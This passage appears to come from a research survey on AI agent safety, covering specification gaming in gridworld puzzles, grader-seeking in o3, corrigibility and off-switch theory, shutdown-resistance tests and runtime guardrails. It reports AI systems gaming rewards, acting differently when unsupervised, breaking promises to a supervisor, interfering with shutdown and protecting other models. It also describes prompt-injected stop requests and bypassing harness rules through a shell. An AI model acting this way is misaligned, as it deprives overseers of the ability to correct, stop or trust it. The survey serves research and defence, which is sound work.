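| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

For GPT-5-mini, the gap in Absent Supervisor is 14.70 points. Each unsupervised crossing of the tile lowers only the hidden score, by 30 points, so the gap corresponds to 49 such crossings in 100 episodes. The supervisor was absent in about half of the episodes, so the model crossed the tile in almost every unsupervised episode. But all four models also preferred the short route when the supervisor was present. Çağatan and Zhao call these results specification gaming, which seems too strong for this puzzle because the models had no information about the punishment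 and so could hardly have been evading it.

Boat Race gives better evidence. At the end of one episode, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, and continued even after writing that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the arrows that it should go round the track, and did so.

An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another puzzle, one tile has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.27, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile, marked I, for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It would probably have behaved differently if it had understood what the tile did.

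The models may have failed because nobody had told them what to do. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 of the Thinking model, which had no such instruction. They conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem. However, the instruction closed 54% of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. They also tested only one model in one puzzle. In Absent Supervisor, where the models also had no information about the punishment, the lack of instructions could still explain the failures.

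### What further training did

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. In this training method, a model attempts the same puzzle several times, and the attempts that score above the group's average are reinforced. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both measures, so the trained models could not have inherited a gap between the two.

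In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth, earning a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that crossed the tile in every episode would lose an average of 15 points to the supervisor's penalty, limiting its visible reward to 35. The model's visible reward of 40 therefore suggests that it had learned to avoid the tile when the supervisor was present, and the 15-point gap between its visible and hidden scores suggests that it crossed whenever the supervisor was absent. The algorithms of 2017 had learned the same behavior. The model's hidden score rose during training because it learned to reach the goal, even though it also learned to cross the tile when unsupervised.

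None of the attempted remedies helped. These were giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the model to explore, showing it ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding it for varying its output. When prompted to explore, the model took longer to settle on the short route but still settled on it. A strong reward for variety made its output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, in which a competent model immediately finds a rewarding route and never tries another. This may explain Boat Race, where completing laps earns as much reward as moving back and forth. It can't be the whole explanation for Absent Supervisor, because an agent that explored every route would still choose to cross the tile when unsupervised, since that route earns a higher visible reward.

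Training helped where the visible reward matched what the designers wanted. All the models improved on a puzzle that moves the hazards between training and testing. Results on the island puzzle were mixed. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal, since both end the episode. Training then reinforced the mistake, because the robot loses a point with every step and so lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering about.

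### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on many tasks, and an automatic grader scores the results. A model can score well by doing each task as intended, or by working out what the grader checks and producing it. The two strategies look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. For each version, they made two copies and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If *f* is a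 behaviour, the measure is

(rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader doesn't).

The second party is necessary because a model that hears only about the grader might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then do a programming task that required it.

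| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its word when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but rarely did otherwise. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model had an incentive to falsify official reports. It also appeared in trivial choices of programming style, though more weakly on some tests. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

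A separate experiment used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised its average preference for the grader's style from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the invented documents never mentioned cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's website, adds that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can learn one trick without reasoning about graders, and a model that does reason about them can behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

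The evidence on how training changes this comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. These versions lacked the safety training that released models get, so the percentages don't describe any product. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the invented documents changed the models in other ways. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on trained limits. If a model has learned to ask permission because a grader rewarded asking, the limit may hold only where the model expects to be graded, and the model would pass ordinary tests without revealing the problem.

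### Knowledge and action

Language models have an advantage that no earlier learner had, because they can learn about harms from text that people wrote, so nobody has to list the harms or cause them. A2C could learn that water was bad only by entering it, whereas a language model that has never deleted a thesis can explain why nobody should delete one that has no backup.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether agents use this knowledge. They collected 328 cases in which an agent with simulated tools had done something risky, and gave each model three tests based on the same cases. In the first, the model read a general description of the case, such as an agent freeing space on a nearly full disk by deleting files without checking whether they matter, and judged whether this was risky. In the second, it read the full record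 of the agent's actions and made the same judgment. In the third, it took the agent's place just before the risky step and continued the task.

Every model recognised over 98% of the risks in general terms. When given the full record, the models recognised between 60% and 88%. When they had to act, only 5% to 26% of their continuations were completely safe. More capable models did not have consistently smaller gaps between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

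The design exaggerates the contrast. Tang and colleagues kept only cases in which some agent had already gone wrong, and a continuation passed only if an automatic judge gave it the top score. The right answer to every question about risk was "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and more recent agents can do much better. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always asked or checked when it should have. But a one-line note about the user's preferences stopped it from doing so in most cases, so its knowledge still doesn't reliably control its behaviour.

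A harness can help a model apply this knowledge. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe continuations from 18% to 55%. The rate reached 80% when a separate call to the same model, given a general description of the situation, reviewed each proposed action. The model evidently already had much of the necessary knowledge, but used it more readily when reviewing actions than when choosing them.

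Training can also reward an agent for acting on what it knows. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a sandbox to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user about sensitive ones. For a sensitive request, the agent earned its reward only if it asked and then followed the answer. It earned nothing if it asked about a harmless request, which discourages needless questions that wear users out. Sha and colleagues report that the trained agents resisted attacks much better and remained about as useful.

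Their training shares some of the gridworlds' weaknesses. The simulated user answered "yes" or "no" at random, so an agent could learn to obey the answer but not which actions deserve a "yes". The agent also learned what was sensitive from labels, so it may generalise as poorly to new tools as the small models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained. In two of the main tests, Sha and colleagues counted any request for confirmation as a successful defence, although in real use the person also has to give the right answer.

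## Stopping a running agent

If an agent doesn't ask for approval and no monitor blocks it, a person can still stop it. For most programs, this takes one command. Stopping an agent is harder if it can predict the command and would gain by avoiding it.

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being stopped. Suppose it earns a reward of 10 for freeing disk space and nothing if someone halts it first. Any easy step that makes a halt less likely then raises its expected reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

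### Making an agent indifferent to its button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair or report broken safety measures, and any agents it builds must be corrigible too.

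"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any agent it builds should obey the button too.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed utility *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces its utility from 10 to 9 if it keeps running.

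| Value of shutting down, *c* | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. That balance is hard to keep, because the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that changes with it, adapted from a technique by their co-author Stuart Armstrong. Let U_N be the normal utility, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. If somebody presses it, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

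f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the odds of a press. It does shut down when told to, but the correction has two flaws.

First, the agent won't put any effort into keeping the button working either, because the correction compensates it for whatever it would lose under U_S. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it leaves out the code that makes the machines obey the shutdown command when including it takes slightly more effort.

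Second, the agent chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

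Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of deception the penalty didn't cover. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson defend a design that Soares and colleagues had considered dangerous, an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent might manipulate people into stopping it, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

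### Learning without learning from interruptions

A learning agent may come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns the robot only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay in, although its owner wanted the boxes carried.

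Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions instead of an event in its environment. They call a learning agent safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on a detail of its learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

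Q-learning: r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here *r* is the reward, γ the discount on later rewards, *s′* the new state and a_next the action the agent actually takes there. If we ignore discounting and count only one trip, a robot that has gone outside gets 1 for carrying a box and 0 if it is shut down. Q-learning uses the best available action, so its target for going out is 1 in any weather. It is safely interruptible without modification. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so its target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. Its estimate for going out settles at 0.5, below the 0.6 for staying in.

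Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the modified version uses an action drawn from the robot's own learned behaviour instead of the one the person imposed.

To learn properly, the robot has to keep trying every action everywhere, so the proofs require the button to fail sometimes, with a chance that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule for which Orseau and Armstrong proved the result, with its constant set to 1, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. They left open whether all algorithms are as easy to fix, and mentioned methods that adjust behaviour directly as a doubtful case. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient, one such method, and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a modification sometimes helps. Developers usually train language models with variants of policy gradient, so the result for Q-learning doesn't show that these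 models are safely interruptible.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the agent's goal instead of its learning rule. Under the rewritten goal, the agent accepts updates and shutdowns sent through a designated channel but is free to avoid other interruptions. In one experiment, a language model received the rewritten version of the goal of passing some tests, and it did not try to avoid shutdown in order to cheat on them.

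### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought an agent should have a positive reason to leave its off switch working, rather than be indifferent to it, because the person holding the switch may know something the agent doesn't.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what U is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

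Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person always judges correctly, they stop the action in the bad case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The incentive to wait is the difference, 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

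Now let the person err a fifth of the time either way, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8,

and Δ is −0.2. The robot does better by not deferring, and it reaches this conclusion while trying to serve the person.

More generally, if *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, deferring is worthwhile in this example only if the person's error rate is below 2p / (1 + p).

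| Chance of harm | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 46% |

A robot that is nearly certain it is right will let a human switch it off only if that human almost never makes mistakes. This is worrying in a safety mechanism, because overconfident agents most need an off switch.

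The kind of error matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less when more is at stake. If such a person wrongly stops the good action 20% of the time, then under the same formula they allow the bad one only 6% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.08, just enough to justify it. At the other extreme, a toddler alone in a self-driving car should not have an off switch at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

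A designer could make the robot less sure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubt makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, because it can no longer tell which one to propose.

A deeper objection is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about the person in another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a related criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and several of his co-authors worked. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour but certain that people want paperclips.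 Soares and colleagues had made the same point in *Corrigibility* with an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Tests of language models

Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, so these theorems don't predict what the model will do when told to stop halfway through a task, and researchers have had to run tests to find out.

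In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. o3 sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately.

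| What the instructions had told the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

With either of the last two wordings, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. Palisade had still seen some resistance when it tried clearer instructions of its own, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. Such instructions are hard to rely on as a guardrail because their effect depends so heavily on phrasing.

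By February 2026 there was still no standard test of interruption in long tasks, so Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one in *ForesightSafety Bench*. It checks whether a model responds correctly when a human interrupts it and it has a strong incentive to continue. Among the 22 models tested, the violation rate was 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Grok 4, 51% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 100% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 33%, while a version tuned for long reasoning scored 100%. Tong and colleagues describe the worst results as "goal fixation". The score also covers unsafe exploration, so it doesn't isolate the response to a stop command.

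*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test in October. The researchers cut off recorded agent sessions at random points, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The sessions came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' conversations with coding agents.

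A model can't tell from the text of a stop request alone whether its operator sent it, so Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check the sender's digital signature. With this check, models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. They also ran a smaller test on the benchmarks without the signature check, and planted false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read.

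| Model | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench: signature check | Failed to stop on Terminal-Bench: no check | Obeyed a planted request: no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
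| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A stop request planted by someone other than the operator is a prompt injection, so a model should ignore it. Without a signature, the models that stopped most readily for their operator mostly stopped for planted requests too. Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the signature check, it stopped for every genuine request. These results strongly support authenticating stop commands, which an operator can do without retraining the model.

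The wording of the stop instruction also affected whether agents stopped. Without the check, agents on Terminal-Bench failed to stop 31% of the time when warned that they had used 95% of their token budget and must stop, but 3% of the time when told that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developers' sessions, where the check was available, Qwen failed to stop 18% of the time when told "Stop now, please".

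With the signature check, the OpenAI and Google models had far lower rates of failing to stop than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had in the test by Tong and colleagues. Qwen showed no such drop. Its 11.7% on Terminal-Bench is between the 8% and 23% of two older Qwen models. The models were newer and the tests differed in almost every respect, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop at OpenAI and Google is progress. Biyani and colleagues also tested only how agents respond to a stop request that has already arrived, so their test would not detect an agent that persuades its operator not to send one.

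### Why some models carry on

The DeepMind team attributed the behaviour in Palisade's test to confusion. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. Its written reasoning often suggested that the notice might be part of the puzzle. When the team moved the shutdown to after the last problem, all three models complied every time, although a drive to stay running should have shown up there too.

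Members of Palisade's team largely agreed that the models were trying to finish their tasks rather than to survive. But they and others did not find this reassuring. According to the argument about fetching coffee, almost any task gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no wish to live. An agent that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems is exactly such a case. The DeepMind researchers reply that a goal set in the prompt can be overruled in the prompt. Sceptics answer that an instruction about shutdown covers only shutdown, and that a model trained on longer tasks may put more weight on finishing them.

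The reasons models gave in *ShutdownMod* support more than one explanation. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the responses that failed to stop described the request as suspicious, though few of those models had used the signature check. In the developers' sessions, 26% put the task first, and 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't explain those failures. Another 19% agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing, which looks like confusion. On SWE-bench, just over half gave no reason. A model's stated reason may also differ from the cause of its behaviour.

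None of these accounts fits well with a University of California study, described by Fortune (2026), in which models acted to preserve other models. A habit of finishing tasks would not obviously produce this behavior. The researchers suggested the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Biyani and colleagues studied only tasks given in the prompt, so their tests also do not cover goals a model might have acquired in training.

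The dispute matters less to an operator if stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model's compliance. A harness can stop sending text to the model and refuse its tool calls. The model's output then can't prevent the stop, provided that the model can't alter the harness.

### What a halt leaves half done

Even a halt that always works can do damage. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the signal comes while it is putting up a building. It could hurt people nearby if it drops control of the machinery at once, but if it takes down what it has built, parts of the agent could keep running for days. Orseau and Armstrong raise the milder case of a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist the shutdown, but it should leave its work in good order beforehand. They thought this case might need a completely different solution.

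Stopping a coding agent can also leave work unfinished or still running. The agent may have moved half of a database, rented a server or scheduled a job for midnight, and stopping the model does not undo or cancel any of these. A harness that kept a list of everything the agent had started could cancel those jobs when it stopped the agent. Snapshots like those in YoloFS would let the user undo half-finished changes to files. A person would still have to sort out a half-finished series of payments.

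Longer tasks make it more necessary to stop an agent and harder to do so cleanly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that a model trained for long-running work failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, then began monitoring whole trajectories and gave users more visibility and control.

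In November, OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is quick for a training run that lasts weeks, and much faster than AISI's response in July, when ending the runs took up to an hour. But an agent with shell access can do damage in less time, as the one at PocketOS did in 9 seconds. The 35 seconds also don't include the time before someone gives the order.

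## How the older research reached the builders of language-model agents

OpenAI's halt system doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and neither did the monitors that Schneider described in 2000. Today's engineers may have taken such ideas from the older research or worked them out for themselves, and the works they cite give some evidence of which.

### Five reference lists

The table covers papers on AgentSpec (Wang et al.), NOMOS (Yu et al.), LeanGuard (Sankar et al.), Soteria (He et al.), and YoloFS (Zhong et al.).

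| System | Cites Schneider on execution monitors | Cites Saltzer and Schroeder on least privilege | Cites the work on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No, but cites a 2011 paper on what monitors can enforce | No | No |
| NOMOS | No | Yes | No |
| LeanGuard | No | No | Yes, two papers from 2017 |
| Soteria | No | No | No |
| YoloFS | No | No | No |

AgentSpec, NOMOS, LeanGuard and Soteria apply written rules to agents' actions, but none of the four papers cites KAoS or Weld and Etzioni's planning constraints.

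Five papers can't represent a whole field. Some other authors did start from the older work, including Ray, who wrote about tool-call gates, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who wrote about institutions for markets.

Soteria's monitor is essentially Schneider's design, although the paper doesn't cite him. It does cite other classics, including Lamport's 1978 paper on the ordering of events, the source of the "before" relation in its rules. It also cites the 1998 report on PDDL, a language for describing actions to planners, which Weld co-wrote, but not Weld's work on preventing harm.

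### Ideas that builders took over

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current defences against prompt injection restate "principles that predate the field". They name three from Saltzer and Schroeder: least privilege, a protection mechanism small enough to verify, and complete mediation, which requires a check on every access.

Sankar and colleagues place LeanGuard in the tradition of shields. They searched for a small change to the agent's own call that the rules would permit, such as sending a refund to the original payment method, which is narrower than a shield's substitute action. They replayed LeanGuard's refusals on τ²-bench, and 252 of these were due to the values in the call. The search found a permitted change for 88 of the 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. It ran only after the agents had finished, so no agent received a repaired call. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent had later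 made the same change itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Success may have had other causes, but the repairs at least resemble what successful agents do.

### Ideas that builders reached again

*GuardAgent* (2024) presents itself as the first work on guardrails for language-model agents. A year later, Wang and colleagues described AgentSpec as the first framework to enforce customisable safety rules on such agents while they run. KAoS already did much the same for other software agents in 2003, though it doesn't refute either claim because both are limited to language models.

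He and colleagues ran into a limit that Schneider had proved: a monitor that can only stop actions can't make something happen later. One of their rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. To enforce it, they require every successful path through the plan to include the reading, and they check for unfinished duties at the end of the task. This divides the work sensibly between the planner and the monitor, and they arrived at it without citing Schneider. Requiring the steps in the opposite order, as Ray's examples suggest, wouldn't work here because an agent can't check a file before writing it.

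YoloFS is just as indirectly related to multi-agent research. Bădică and colleagues describe an older model called Agents and Artifacts, in which programmers put rules into the objects that agents share. A shared document, for instance, might let an agent lock a section and then block edits from anyone else. YoloFS similarly builds controls into the filesystem instead of the agent. Zhong and colleagues reached this design through operating systems research, such as Solitude (2008), which confined untrusted programs to separate copies of files.

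### Ideas that builders left aside

Many coding harnesses violate complete mediation because an agent can use the shell to bypass the rules on the harness's built-in tools. The developers may have known the principle and accepted the gap, since agents need a shell for so much of their work.

NOMOS does not test whether its rules together make an action impossible, a check that Shoham and Tennenholtz's work on social laws would have suggested. Its compiler checks each rule separately to make sure that the rule doesn't block the tool needed to satisfy it. Suppose one rule blocks the order lookup until the agent has verified the customer's identity, and another blocks the identity check until the agent has looked up the order. Each rule passes, but together they prevent the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-rule file with this kind of defect loads without a warning.

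Under the 1995 definition, a law is useful only if agents can still reach every state they need to reach, so this pair of rules would fail. Testing for usefulness is slow in general, but it should be easy for rules like these. A program could start with the tools that no rule blocks, add every tool whose conditions those tools can satisfy, and repeat until it finds no more. Any tool left over is permanently blocked.

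### Why the older guardrails should still work

The argument for using the older work is that guardrails outside an agent, such as Schneider's monitors and KAoS, never depended on how the agent decides. Sankar and colleagues make the same point about LeanGuard, whose guarantee concerns "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning". The guarantee holds for any model, as long as every consequential call passes through the monitor and the monitor's information is correct.

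If this is right, a guardrail should keep working when its owner replaces the model. Yu and colleagues tested this prediction by running the same compiled airline rules with two unrelated models.

| Model | Changes that broke a rule: no gate | Changes that broke a rule: NOMOS gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

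The gate eliminated most violations with both models. Llama made very few changes to the database under the gate, so its 7.1% is uncertain, but it completed more tasks than before.

In the banking tests on AgentDojo, no money reached the attacker's account with either model. But the rules allow payments to anyone the customer has paid before, and agents sometimes sent the payment the attacker requested to one of those people instead. Gemma did so in 8 of 288 tests and Llama in 11 of 140. The gate enforced the same limits on both models, but behavior within those limits still depended on the model.

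### Where the older assumptions fail

The counterargument is that older designs assumed a fixed vocabulary, a finite set of actions and agents whose designers knew how they worked.

Newer systems still partly assume a fixed vocabulary. NOMOS can express a rule only in terms of 34 named conditions across three customer-service domains, and a programmer had to write a test for each condition. This works for an airline whose agent has 14 tools, but less well for an assistant whose users may ask for anything.

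A shell removes the limit on which actions an agent can take. When Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it blocked 24,461 calls during attacks. About 13% of these used tools whose effects LeanGuard can't model, such as a general shell. LeanGuard blocks all such calls, which is safe but would leave a coding agent able to do very little. This problem may be growing, since Zhong and colleagues note that some developers now recommend agents whose only tool is a shell.

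Language models also act through ordinary sentences, which older systems rarely had to interpret. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent asking a shop's agent for a price. In FIPA-ACL, a standard message language for older agents, the buyer's agent would label this message as a request. An electronic institution could accept or reject messages based on these labels. A language-model agent can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!" without a label, so the recipient has to infer its purpose.

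An agent can also do harm through its words alone. In DTap's customer-service and travel tests, attacks that worked through the agent's reply succeeded 41% of the time without LeanGuard and 30% with it.

### Norms without a known mechanism

The assumption that designers know how their agents work matters most for theories of norms. Multi-agent researchers usually say that a norm has emerged when a set share of agents, anywhere from 35% to 100%, has adopted a behaviour through a specified mechanism such as learning or punishment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that this definition can't be used for language models because it assumes that researchers built the mechanism into the agents, which nobody has done for a language model.

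One proposal is to look for norms in behaviour alone. A researcher would check whether a group settles on a common behaviour, then remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the behaviour disappears. Repeating the experiment would show whether other groups settle on something different. If every group settles on the same behaviour, the situation probably dictates it and it isn't a norm.

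This objection seems right when the aim is to explain how norms arise. It has less force against electronic institutions, whose designers write the rules themselves and mainly need to know whether a penalty changes what agents do. Designers can use Anagnou and Salge's test, by which an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. The firms in the market experiment had a stake in profit by this test, but designers would have to repeat it for agents with other instructions.

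Language models may also let agents work without knowing the norms in advance. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) points out that older agents often needed this knowledge, which is unrealistic in open systems where norms change. It calls on multi-agent researchers to build language-model agents that can discover norms and reason about them.

### Complaints from multi-agent researchers

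Some of those researchers think that newcomers have ignored their field. Bădică and colleagues describe two critiques from 2025. In one, La Malfa, Wooldridge and others argue that many so-called multi-agent systems of language models lack real autonomy and social interaction. Developers train the models to answer a user, which does little to prepare them for dealing with other agents. The critics also warn that developers are "revisiting problems" that the older literature has already addressed. In the other, Vicent Botti asks whether "agentic AI" is reinventing the wheel.

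Bădică and colleagues agree that "agentic" is largely a new name for an old subject, but they only partly accept the charge of reinvention. They see agents that communicate in natural language as "a new kind of wheel", much more flexible than the old one, with failures that researchers are still discovering. This is a fair reply about communication, but it doesn't justify neglecting older work on enforcement, where the problem hasn't changed, as with NOMOS's paired rules.

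### Why the connections were lost

The best-supported explanation is that the researchers belong to separate communities. Bădică and colleagues note that multi-agent research has its own conference and journal. Wang and colleagues presented AgentSpec at a software engineering conference, and Zhong and colleagues presented YoloFS at an operating systems conference. The older works in the five reference lists also fit this explanation, because they mostly come from fields close to each paper's methods: runtime verification for AgentSpec, program proofs for Soteria, and filesystems for YoloFS. The reference lists are indirect evidence, because authors don't cite everything they have read.

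The older field's low standing may also have contributed. Bădică and colleagues recall that many people considered agents a niche or "exotic" subject, that some agent software fell behind current engineering standards, and that an attempt to standardise agents through FIPA failed. They worry that the rapid growth of language-model agents encourages a shallow understanding of earlier work. These are informed opinions from people in the field, who did not measure how much each factor mattered.

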